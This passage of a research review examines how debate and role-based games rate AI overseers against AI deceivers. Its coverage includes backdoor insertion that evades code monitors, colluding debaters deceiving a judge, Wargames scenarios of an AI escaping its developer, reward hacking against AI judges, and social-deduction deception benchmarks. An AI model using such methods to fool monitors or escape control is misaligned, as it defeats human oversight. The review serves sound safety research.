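For the belief-conditioned ratings, Carro and colleagues split each model into an "aligned" player, which argues for the model's own view, and a "misaligned" player, which argues against it. The aligned player had the higher rating for all four models. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when each argued for its own view, but its overall rating was lower because its rating dropped more when it argued against its own view. A high overall rating can thus reflect skill at defending positions the model itself rejects, which developers may not want to train.

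The judge's own opinions could explain much of the aligned players' lead. An aligned debater can face a misaligned one only when both models hold the same view and one of them has to argue against it. The judge may well share that view, and some of the questions are easy, such as whether to cheat in an exam. Across the 24 verdicts on each question in simultaneous debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing for it. Having each model argue both sides can't remove this effect from the comparison between aligned and misaligned arguments.

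A further test fits that explanation. The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of a question, without identifying which side that model preferred. GPT-5-chat more often picked the misaligned argument, the one against the writing model's preference, as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the misaligned arguments were at least as good, the aligned ones may have won because the judge liked their conclusions. Carro and colleagues instead suggest that arguing against one's own view takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt that this explanation, which comes from research on human lying, applies to models.

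The experiment cannot measure the judge's accuracy because its questions have no right answers. Applying the same split to questions with known answers would give each debater four ratings, including one for wrong answers it would have chosen itself. That rating matters most when the overseen system is sincerely mistaken. The usual rating for incorrect answers averages these cases with the more common ones in which a model defends an answer it would have rejected.

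### Training debaters to win

Training changes the arguments a model writes, whereas best-of-N picks among those it can already write. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters and found that the judge became more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They again used QuALITY, with two-round debates.

They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and first had it imitate transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. The model then wrote pairs of alternative speeches for the same side of the same debate. For each speech, the researchers continued the debate to its end and recorded how confident the judge was in that side. This confidence served as the speech's score, r. They converted the two scores into a probability that the first speech was better:

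P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

where γ sets how much a difference in score counts. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to two speeches instead of two players. Training then adjusted the model so that its relative preference for the two speeches matched P. The procedure needs no answer key.

Arnesen and colleagues measured skill by running a round-robin between versions of the model from different stages of training, fitting Elo ratings, and converting each rating into a predicted win rate against an average debater. They measured the judge's accuracy separately, in self-play. Training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points (p < 10^-6), whereas Radhakrishnan had found no significant gain.

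Training consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate. In a variant called double consultancy, the judge sees both sides' speeches together, but neither side sees the other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, which suggests that much of debate's benefit comes from letting the judge compare two cases. Unlike in debate, however, judge accuracy in double consultancy did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive.

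The experiment extends Khan and colleagues' result from selecting stronger debaters to training them, but it tests the same kind of disadvantage. The judge is a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers fine-tuned on earlier verdicts, mostly to make its confidence more reliable. It is a more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage is that it cannot see the story.

Training against a judge can also teach a model to please the judge without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward. It reports that debate kept the judge reliable under this pressure, raised the peak accuracy of the answers, and prevented the later decline. It also describes a similar experiment on mathematics with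 a weaker judge, where answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Such wins raise the critic's Elo rating as much as any others, so its rating can rise while its criticism gets worse.

### Which judges gain from debate

The ratings so far are for different debaters with the same judge. Several studies vary the judge and measure how often it is right, without fitting Elo ratings. Their results show where debate helped, but they provide no rating gap for predicting how a different judge would do.

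Kenton and colleagues found that on extractive tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate with debate than when answering without the article. On closed tasks, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone. Of the two judges of intermediate strength, GPT-3.5 improved significantly (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not (p = 0.1).

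In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal try to identify what a judge needs to benefit from debate. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. The judge sees everything the debaters see. They compare this with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The last column gives the difference in macro-F1, a score that averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

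| Task | Debater and its solve rate | Judge and its solve rate | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4, not significant |
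| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but in only 16–31% in debate, where it started summarising the critic's claims instead of checking them. The judge's own solve rate doesn't explain the results, since Gemini 3 Flash solved the fewest problems and gained a great deal.

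Because they had only five pairings, the researchers treat this as a hypothesis. If it holds, a debater's Elo rating leaves out what matters most to the judge, which is whether the debater is better than the judge at recognising a correct solution. A critic can be highly persuasive without having that advantage. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

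On harder questions, debate can leave a weak judge no better off than guessing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered 19.6% correctly alone and 49.2% after a debate, while choosing at random between the two models' answers would give 50%.

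The same judges did better, at 57.0%, when they read each model's arguments separately. They reached 62.1% with the method Jiang and colleagues propose, in which the two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. Always accepting the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have done slightly better, at 64.6%.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the judge and the test. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini was right after 64% to 69% of debates and Gemma-3-4B after 47% to 50%. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still, GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time, worse than if it had guessed at random between two answers. When the researchers tried stronger judges with one of the two pairs of models, debate did slightly better than their own method.

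Human judges may benefit from debate where small models do not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is not far above guessing. Accuracy did not improve after consultancy.

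The model judges in the next table received no such beliefs and started from what they already knew:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B judged most of the claims correctly before reading the arguments, but did no better than chance afterwards.

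The comparison between people and models is fairer when both start with false beliefs equally often. Carro and colleagues therefore wrote a true or a false belief into the model judges' instructions, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by ten percentage points and GPT-4o's by seven, but did not significantly change the accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on which model replaced the human judge, an experimenter could conclude that debate corrects mistaken overseers or that it has no effect on them.

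## Separate ratings for guards and deceivers in four games

Predicting how a judge would do against a debater it has never faced requires ratings for both. Engels and colleagues provide these ratings for debate and three other games in a study published in April 2025 and revised that October. They found that general capability approximately predicts how well a model plays each game, but the pattern differs between games and between the two roles. A win also shows different things about the winner depending on the game and role, and some of the patterns look less informative once the scoring is clear.

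### Fourteen models in both roles

Engels and colleagues measure each model's general capability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The scores run from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o as OpenAI served it in early 2025. In a forum post about the study, the researchers count 15 models but list 14. The missing one may be Qwen-Plus, which appears in some plots for the Backdoor Code game. Gemini Pro is absent from debate because the service that hosted it had dropped it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is absent from Wargames because it kept refusing to play.

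Each of the 14 models plays Guard against every model playing Houdini, including a copy of itself, which makes 196 pairings. The researchers fit 28 ratings to the results by minimising cross-entropy, giving each model one rating as Guard and one as Houdini.

The researchers calculate error bars by resampling the results 200 times and refitting the ratings each time. The error bars reflect chance variation in the games played, but not how much the ratings would change under different prompts or rules, or whether companies may have changed their hosted models during the experiments. Most of the games were played between 20 February and 20 April 2025, and the researchers doubt that any such model changes mattered much.

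| Game | The Guard wins if | Guard rating as capability rises | Houdini rating as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | the villagers vote out the hidden Mafia player | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises |
| Debate | the judge picks the right answer | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | no working hidden fault gets past it | Rises slowly | Rises faster, from a lower start |
| Wargames | the narrator rules that the AI did not escape | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

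### Mafia

Mafia is a party game in which one player, the Mafia, secretly works against the rest, the villagers. The Mafia kills a villager each night, and the survivors talk and then vote one player out each day. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, and the Mafia wins if it is the last player left. The Guard model plays the villagers as separate characters, and the Houdini model plays the Mafia.

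In one game between copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a villager called Emma described how she would behave if she were the Mafia and admitted that she was behaving exactly that way. She then challenged Mary, who was the Mafia, to say what she would do differently. Mary answered that Emma might be setting her up, since any answer could make her look more suspicious. A third player then asked the group to drop the hypotheticals and look at what people had done.

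Both ratings rise with general capability, but the Guards' rating rises faster. So when two equally capable models play each other, the villagers win more often as the models' capability increases. Engels and colleagues consider this good for oversight.

A fair share of the villagers' wins could be luck. If every vote removed a player at random, the villagers would still win 33% of games with four players, 47% with six and 54% with eight under the rules above, because a larger group gets more votes before it runs out of villagers. Villagers who vote at random therefore do well, although Engels and colleagues treat debate as the only game in which a random player does. Going from four players to eight adds 150 points to the rating of villagers with no skill, so the gap between Guards and Houdinis at equal capability reflects the number of players as well as the models. The slopes are more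 informative, since the number of players is the same for weak and strong models.

Villagers can also win without catching anyone in a lie. When the two models differ, all the villagers write in one model's style and the Mafia writes in the other's, and a capable Guard might notice the difference. That clue disappears when a model plays against a copy of itself, so one could test for this by checking whether Guards do worse against their own copies than their ratings predict. If they do, some of the Guards' steeper slope reflects an ability to recognise writing styles, which would be much less useful against a deceiver that imitated the villagers' style.

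### Debate with the judge as a player

For debate, Engels and colleagues use the prompts of Kenton and colleagues and draw 20 questions from each of four collections. On TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA (logic exercises), the judge can see everything the debaters see. On QuALITY and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), only the debaters can see the text.

On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rise with general capability while debaters' ratings stay flat. QuALITY and PrOntoQA show the same pattern, with more noise on PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, both ratings are mostly flat, so the most capable judges did little better than the least capable. This may be because one good quotation from the passage is enough for even a weak judge to answer most yes-or-no questions, but nobody has checked this.

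Each collection has only 20 questions, so a judge that gets 75% of such questions right in the long run could easily score 60% or 90% on a particular set. Testing a judge against a dozen more debaters adds debates but no new questions, so a judge that happens to be strong on those 20 topics will score well against every debater. This worry applies more to a single judge's rating than to the trend, which draws on 13 judges and appears in three of the four collections.

 

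The judge's own knowledge also affects these ratings, as it did on Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks. If every judge ignored the debaters on TruthfulQA, more capable judges would still win more often, and the choice of debater would make no difference. The Guards' line would rise and the Houdinis' line would be flat. Engels and colleagues found this pattern, so their TruthfulQA results are compatible with judges gaining nothing from debate. QuALITY is better evidence, because a judge that has never seen the story has little information besides the debaters' arguments. A rising line for judges on QuALITY suggests that capable judges make better use of those arguments.

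### Persuasiveness and the Houdini rating

Engels and colleagues write in their forum post that debaters seem to stagnate as general capability increases. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 tournaments, the underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating. These findings are compatible because the two ratings measure different things.

Khan and colleagues rated debaters against each other, whereas in the four-game study the debaters' opponent is the judge. The forum post calls both debaters Houdini, and the table of win rates has a single Houdini for each result, so one model evidently argues both sides. Houdini wins when the judge picks the wrong answer, so one copy of the model is working towards a Houdini win while the other works against it.

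A derivation that is not in the paper connects the two kinds of rating. For a fixed judge with Guard rating G and a debater with Houdini rating H, the judge's accuracy depends on the gap H − G. Under Khan and colleagues' rating model, accuracy in self-play depends in the same way on I − C, the debater's incorrect rating minus its correct rating.

Both gaps describe the same debates, so they must be equal, and

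H = G − (C − I)

For a given judge, then, the Houdini rating is the truth's advantage with its sign reversed, plus a constant. The debater's overall persuasiveness has dropped out. Here are four invented debaters facing a judge with a Guard rating of 100:

| Debater | Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Judge accuracy | Houdini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 0 | 64% | 0 |
| Better at both sides equally | 400 | 300 | 64% | 0 |
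| Better mainly at defending the truth | 400 | 200 | 76% | −100 |
| Better mainly at defending falsehoods | 300 | 300 | 50% | 100 |

The second debater would easily beat the first in a tournament, yet the two have identical Houdini ratings. The third is as good as the second at defending right answers and far more persuasive than the first, but it has the lowest Houdini rating of the four. "Stagnate" is therefore a misleading word for a flat line, because the debaters may have improved a great deal, as long as they improved equally at defending right and wrong answers. Finding out would require debates between different models in front of the same judge.

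Khan and colleagues found that on QuALITY, the truth's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. If more capable models are more persuasive, the formula predicts that their Houdini ratings on QuALITY should fall, but in the four-game study they stayed flat. The forum post calls the debate result similar to Khan and colleagues', but this is true only of the results for judges, and the results for debaters are a partial failure to replicate.

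Several differences between the studies could account for this. Khan and colleagues' main judge was GPT-4-Turbo, while Engels and colleagues' judges range down to a model with three billion parameters, and a Houdini rating averages over all of them. If better debaters help strong judges but don't help weak ones, or even mislead them, the average could be flat. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was the only one that gained nothing from debate on tasks with a hidden text. Because of best-of-N selection, Khan and colleagues' debaters also differed in how much computation they used, as well as in capability. And with questions from only 20 stories, noise could obscure a gentle downward slope.

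A flat line is less surprising on TruthfulQA, because Kenton and colleagues had already found that the advantage of arguing for the truth did not clearly grow with debating skill on tasks without a text hidden from the judge.

Engels and colleagues take the flat line as a promising sign that a specialised overseer could stay effective against extremely persuasive systems. This reading has some merit for debate as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it. Their protocol always gives a strong debater an equally strong opponent, and it would be useful to know that replacing both with more capable models does not harm the judge's performance. But the debates provide no evidence about persuasive systems in general, because the judge never faced a persuasive liar without an equally persuasive opponent. Consultancy would provide that evidence, and Khan and colleagues saw accuracy fall in that game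 as the consultant became more persuasive.

The result also depends on both copies trying to win. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that models may argue better for some positions for reasons unrelated to truth. Cooperation is a particular concern when both debaters are the same model, because they share whatever aims they have. A cooperating pair would have a very high Houdini rating, and no one could have predicted it from the ratings of honest competitors.

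### Backdoor Code

In Backdoor Code, Houdini receives a correct program and has to add a hidden fault that makes it give a wrong result in some particular case while still passing its existing tests. The Guard reads the altered program and decides whether it contains such a fault. The game follows earlier research on AI control, which studies how to get useful work from a model that might be trying to cause harm. The 225 programs come from APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests, and all solve competition-level problems.

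Houdini has up to five attempts at each program. If none produces a fault that works, Houdini loses before the Guard reads anything. If one does, the Guard gives five independent verdicts and the majority decides. Majority voting exaggerates differences between Guards. A Guard that spots a fault 60% of the time on a single reading catches it 68% of the time by majority, while one that spots it 40% of the time catches it only 32% of the time.

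Strong and weak Guards have similar win rates against a given Houdini. Houdini ratings start much lower than Guard ratings but climb more steeply as models get stronger. Still, the strongest Houdinis don't win clearly more than half their games, even against the weakest Guards. Engels and colleagues note that if the trend continued, a future model could be better as Houdini than as Guard, and they call the pattern concerning for real deployments.

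What improves with capability is the coding. More capable models produced working faults for many more of the programs. Once a fault worked, though, it was no more likely to get past the Guard if a more capable model had written it. Houdini's chance of winning is the product of two numbers:

P(Houdini wins) = P(the fault works) × P(the Guard misses it, given that it works)

Suppose the Guard misses half of all working faults, whoever wrote them. A Houdini whose faults work for 10% of the programs wins 5% of its games and trails the Guard by 511 points. A Houdini that programs better, with faults that work for 50% of the programs, wins 25% and trails by 191. The second Houdini is therefore rated 320 points higher, although it is no better at hiding faults.

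Raising the share of working faults from 50% to 100% would add another 191 points to Houdini's rating and bring it level with the Guard's. Any further gain would have to come from better concealment, which did not improve with capability in this experiment, so the steep slope does not on its own support the forecast that Houdinis will overtake Guards. The need for a working fault also helps explain why the strongest Houdinis did not get beyond a 50% win rate. The most successful models produced a working fault for only about half of the 225 programs, which caps their win rate at about that level even against a Guard that never objects.

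The finding about concealment also calls for some caution, because it comes from one Guard, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and compares models on different sets of programs. A weak model's working faults are presumably concentrated in the easier programs, while a strong model's include harder ones. If faults are easier to see in one kind of program than in the other, the comparison mixes a model's skill at hiding faults with how hard they are to see in those programs. Comparing only programs for which both models succeeded would remove this problem but leave a much smaller sample.

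Guard ratings in this game are flawed because the Guard reads only programs that contain a working fault, so a Guard that flagged every program would win every game. Such a Guard would be useless in a software company, where nearly all changes are harmless. Debate and Mafia do not reward blanket suspicion, because the judge in Debate must choose between two answers and the villagers in Mafia can remove only one player a day. This scoring may partly explain why the Guards' line is nearly flat, since a weak model that flags everything could match a strong model that looks carefully and sometimes clears a faulty program. Adding unaltered programs and counting false alarms as losses would show whether more capable Guards are better at telling faulty programs from unaltered ones.

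Most of the faults that succeeded were simple changes to short programs, and Engels and colleagues say human reviewers would typically find them obvious. Real software spans many files, so a deceiver has more places to hide a fault and a reviewer has more code to read. Engels and colleagues also warn against being reassured by a high Guard win rate, since missing fewer than 1% of faults could still be disastrous in critical software.

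### Wargames

Wargames is a role-playing exercise about an AI that tries to escape from the company that built it. Houdini plays the AI, and the Guard plays a monitor that tries to contain it. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, acts as the narrator and decides what happens. The game lasts five simulated months. Each month, each player sends the narrator five planned actions, and the narrator combines them into a story and tells each player only what that player could have observed. After the fifth month, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped.

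Each pairing played 50 games. Without Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 13 remaining models on the researchers' list make 169 pairings, or 8,450 games. Each model's average win rate in each role therefore has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a shortage of games can't explain why the Houdinis' line is mostly flat.

Engels and colleagues suggest that it is flat because all the models think of the same kinds of plan. They had Gemini 2.5 search 100 of the narrator's summaries for Houdini's strategies, sorted these into eight broad categories, and found that most models used them in similar proportions. However, one model's plans could still be much better than another's within the same category, and this analysis would miss the difference.

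Another possible explanation is the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decides whether each plan works. If it cannot tell an excellent plan from a passable one, or favors a certain kind of story, excellent planning will go unrewarded. The transcripts contain signs of such habits. A scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma appears in about 12% of them, usually as the person the AI is trying to win over, and the researchers traced the name to a character on a chatbot website. The narrator is also a player, and has the second-highest Chatbot Arena score of the models in the study. Testing the same plans with a different narrator would help separate the players' skill from the narrator's bias.

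Guards' ratings do rise, which shows that the narrator responds to something in the monitor's plans. That could be sound security thinking, or it could be detail or a confident tone, which the narrator might reward whether or not the measures would work. In either case, the model might be unable to carry out its plan, a limit that Engels and colleagues stress. The AI escaped in a large share of the games, but they draw no conclusion from that and regard the exercise mainly as a measure of how creatively models devise plans for escape and containment.

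The researchers also changed the rules several times. They limited the players to five actions and told the narrator to be strict, hoping that a more realistic game would make Houdini's rating rise with capability, but this made no significant difference. The final version came from repeated attempts to make the game harder for Houdini, so the overall balance between the two roles reflects those decisions at least as much as it reflects the models. The slopes are less affected by those decisions, since they held up when the rules changed.

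The researchers' accounts of the Houdini slope differ. In the paper, including the October 2025 version, they describe Houdini's rating as mostly constant. In the forum post, Engels and colleagues write that both ratings increase with general capability, the Guard's more steeply and with a much cleaner fit. A shallow line through scattered points could fit either description, and in both accounts Guards improve faster than Houdinis. The difference would matter when extrapolating to much stronger models, because even a small slope could add up to a large change in rating over a large gap in capability.

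Leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku was probably the right choice, because counting its refusals as losses would have given it a low rating that reflected its training rather than its ability. But a model that agrees to play the escaping AI may still do it half-heartedly, with the reluctance that Khan and colleagues saw in their debaters. If that reluctance grows with capability, it will flatten the Houdinis' line. A system that actually wanted to escape would not be reluctant, so its rating could be well above the line.

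### Designing games that favour the overseer

Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should start with Guards ahead, so that an overseer beats an equally capable opponent. Guards' ratings should also climb steeply with capability, while Houdinis' ratings climb slowly or not at all. By these standards, debate looks best and Backdoor Code is the most worrying.

The first lesson is sound within limits, because whoever deploys a model often controls some of the rules. The size of the village shifts the odds in Mafia, and a company can similarly decide how many reviewers read a change. It has much less control over whether the model can write working code, and models' difficulty doing so accounts for a good part of the Guards' advantage in Backdoor Code. That advantage will shrink as models get better at coding, even if the rules stay the same.

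The second lesson is riskier to apply because a Houdini line can be flat for two reasons. Overseers may be able to neutralise skilled deception, which is what a designer wants, or the game may not reward it. The second reason applies to debate, where one copy's skill cancels the other's, and perhaps to Wargames, where the narrator may not detect the skill. A designer who searched only for flat Houdini lines would probably collect games that don't reward skilled deception. Best-of-N selection can test for this. Houdini drafts many plans and submits the one that a separate model, chosen for its expertise, ranks as most dangerous. If Houdini's rating doesn't rise even when human experts agree that the selected plans are better, the game isn't measuring the ability its designers are worried about.

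## Ratings for deceiving and for detecting in social deduction games

In social deduction games such as Mafia, a few players secretly work against the rest. Engels and colleagues found that as models become more capable, they improve faster as Mafia villagers than as the hidden Mafia player. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found the opposite in *Among Us*, another social deduction game, where stronger models were better deceivers but hardly better detectors. Both studies derive each model's rating from team results, and part of the disagreement may come from how they do this.

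### Impostors and crewmates

Among Us is a video game that researchers have converted to text for language models. Five crewmates and two impostors move around a spaceship. The crewmates have tasks to finish, while the impostors pretend to do tasks and look for chances to kill. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote to eject a suspect. The crew wins by finishing every task or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win if they kill enough crewmates to no longer be outnumbered, or if the game reaches its limit of 50 time steps.

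Golechha and Garriga-Alonso told the models the rules but gave them no examples of deceptive play. They ran 2,054 games, filling the seven seats in each at random from 18 models released between early 2024 and spring 2025. On average, each model was an impostor about 228 times and a crewmate about 571 times.

Each model has a "deception Elo" from its games as an impostor and a "detection Elo" from its games as a crewmate. Both start at 1500, and a program updates them after every game, as chess federations do. The usual rating formula gives an impostor's expected chance of winning, E, with the crewmates' average rating as the opponent's. An impostor rated R before the game then has a new rating of

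R + 32 × (S − E)

where S is 1 if the impostors win and 0 if they lose. An impostor rated 1600 that faces a crew averaging 1500 should win 64% of the time, so it gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a loss. Both impostors are on the winning side if either survives to win, so a model can gain points in a game where the crew ejected it at the first meeting.

A rating updated this way keeps fluctuating even if the player's skill stays the same, with a standard deviation of about 53 points in evenly matched games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso average the ratings over 1,000 random resamplings of the games, which should cancel most of this fluctuation. The absolute ratings still deserve little weight, because two plots of the deception ratings from the same games use different ranges, 1500 to 1900 in one and 1350 to 1650 in the other.

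Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, had much higher deception ratings than other models, but their detection ratings were no better than those of smaller models that do not reason this way. Newer models also tended to have higher deception ratings but not higher detection ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are improving more at deceiving than at detecting. They add that the game measures how well a model can deceive, not how willing it is to do so elsewhere.

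### From a team's win to one player's rating

The update rule compares an impostor with the average crewmate and leaves out the other impostor. A weak model with a strong partner therefore gets credit for the partner's play. If partners are assigned at random, this effect averages out over a few hundred games.

However, random team-mates also reduce the effect of a model's own skill, especially on a larger team. Suppose a team plays at the average strength of its members, and a new model is 200 points stronger than the rest of the field in both roles. The model raises its team's strength by 100 points when it is one of two impostors, but by only 40 when it is one of five crewmates.

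| Role | Rise in the team's average | Win rate in an otherwise even game | Model's measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor, one of two | 100 points | 64% | 100 points |
| Crewmate, one of five | 40 points | 56% | 40 points |

The model would appear to be 60 points better at deceiving than at detecting, although its skill is the same in both.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso do not correct for this. They plot each model's deception rating against its detection rating and draw a line with a slope of one through the averages. Most reasoning models lie above the line, which they interpret as a tilt towards deception. Drawing the line through the averages allows for rules that favour one side, but a slope of one is right only if a point of detection and a point of deception are worth the same. If team size compresses detection ratings by a factor of 2.5, strong models will land above the line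 and weak ones below it, even if every model is equally good at both roles. The deception ratings in the plot do span about twice the range of the detection ratings.

Dilution alone can't explain the missing trend in detection ratings, because it can shrink a trend but not remove it. If newer models had gained 150 points as impostors, equal progress as crewmates would still have added about 60 points to their detection ratings. With 571 games per model, the standard error of a detection rating is only about 15 points, so a 60-point rise should have been visible.

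### Unequal sides

Changing the rules can also change ratings when skill stays the same. Under the Mafia rules described earlier, villagers who vote at random win 54% of games with eight players. If there are two hidden players instead of one, and they win once they equal the others in number, the same villagers win only 23%, which lowers their rating by 241 points.

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) showed in *Mafia* that, without special roles, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of mafiosi grows with the square root of the number of players, so a group four times as large needs only twice as many mafiosi. If the game adds a single detective, who learns other players' true roles, the number of mafiosi must grow in proportion to the group to keep the chances comparable. Villager ratings from games with a detective therefore cannot be compared with ratings from games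 without one.

Most Werewolf games have such a role, called the seer. Werewolf is Mafia under another name, with werewolves as the hidden players. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results, from 31,472 Werewolf games run on Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions. Each game has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers.

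Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reject ordinary Elo ratings for this game because the ratings mix a model's skill with its luck in which roles it gets. Suppose the village wins 70% of games and all models are equally good. A model that is a werewolf in 25% of its games will win 60% overall, but one that is a werewolf in 35% will win 56% and appear 28 Elo points weaker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead estimate how much each model contributes to winning in each role, and combine these contributions into an overall rating.

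Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that models were not generally stronger on one side than the other. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings and contributed positively both as werewolves and in the village roles. GPT-5 mini had the lowest rating and strongly negative contributions in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were weak specifically as seers. The researchers suggest that these two models struggle to share what they know without drawing suspicion, which is a problem of persuasion more than of detection.

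*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) separates these abilities in a small version of Mafia with one mafioso, one detective and one villager. Its model gives the mafioso a skill at deceiving (m), the detective a skill at disclosing what it knows (d), and the villager a sensitivity to what the other two say (v). The mafia's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(m − d)))

A villager with no sensitivity votes at random, and a more sensitive one follows the better speaker more reliably, whichever side that speaker is on. If the mafioso leads by one unit, raising the villager's sensitivity, v, from 0.5 to 2 increases the mafia's win rate from 62% to 88%. If the detective leads by one unit, the same change cuts the mafia's win rate from 38% to 12%. When each speaker leads equally often, villagers at either sensitivity win half their games, so a rating based only on villagers' wins would treat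 them as equal.

Public leaderboards differ in how far they separate deceiving from detecting. The leaderboard in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* gives each model a single "Equilibrium Rating" in Werewolf. Clocktower Radio, a leaderboard for the game Blood on the Clocktower, fits one Bradley–Terry rating but also lists separate win rates for the good and evil sides. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that its six hidden-role games alone reproduce its overall ranking of models across many kinds of game. This suggests that models that do well at hidden-role games also tend to do well across its whole collection, but a pooled rating cannot show whether the stronger models earned their ratings as deceivers or as detectors.

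*Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, from the company Foaster, gives seven models separate ratings as werewolf and villager, based on ten matches between each pair. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the schedule as ten games per role. Each role rating therefore uses about 30 games by the first description or 60 by the second, which implies a standard error of about 63 or 45 points near even odds. The gap between a model's two ratings is noisier, so only a large gap would be informative.

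### Winning without deceiving

Winning Among Us doesn't always take skill at deceiving or detecting. An impostor can win without fooling anyone by staying out of sight until time runs out, and a crew can eject the right player on a hunch. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) used more than 8,700 games of a modified Among Us to test how closely ratings follow the skills they are supposed to measure.

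Before and after each meeting, every surviving player reports a probability that each other player is an impostor. Mirakhor scores detection by how close these probabilities are to the truth. An impostor's deception score is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion of it during the meeting. If their average estimate rises from 40% to 55%, the score is −15 percentage points.

Across 20 models playing against one another, the crewmate rating correlated strongly with detection (r = 0.81). The impostor rating correlated only weakly with deception (r = 0.22) and somewhat better with a measure that combines progress towards the impostor's goal with survival (r = 0.47). Replacing Elo with Bradley–Terry or TrueSkill gave similar results. With so few models, the true correlation between the impostor rating and deception could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strong, but a correlation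 of 0.22 is a poor basis for calling the rating a measure of deception.

When each of the 21 models played against copies of itself, its impostors were, on average, more suspected after meetings than before. The measure misses some successful deception, because an impostor that nobody suspects before the meeting has no suspicion to remove, and one that limits the damage after a witnessed kill still gets a negative score.

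Mirakhor's changes to the game may also have made the models' lies more alike. In the original version, impostors sometimes confessed to killings or failed to produce an alibi. The modified program offers each impostor three ready-made lies that fit the map and the state of play, and it rejects self-incriminating statements. With this check on, the share of impostor statements containing a deceptive alibi rose from 18% to 55%. The program also compares claims about location with the game's records and can alert listeners when it detects a lie. Because it helps weak impostors invent a story and may expose a strong impostor's good one, differences in deceptive skill are less likely to show.

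*WOLF*, a Werewolf benchmark, also measures deception and detection separately by examining individual statements. Such measures avoid dividing credit for a team's win among its members, but a statement can be deceptive without helping its speaker win, so team results and measures of belief or speech have to be read together.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who plays each side | Which role improves more with capability |
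|---|---|---|
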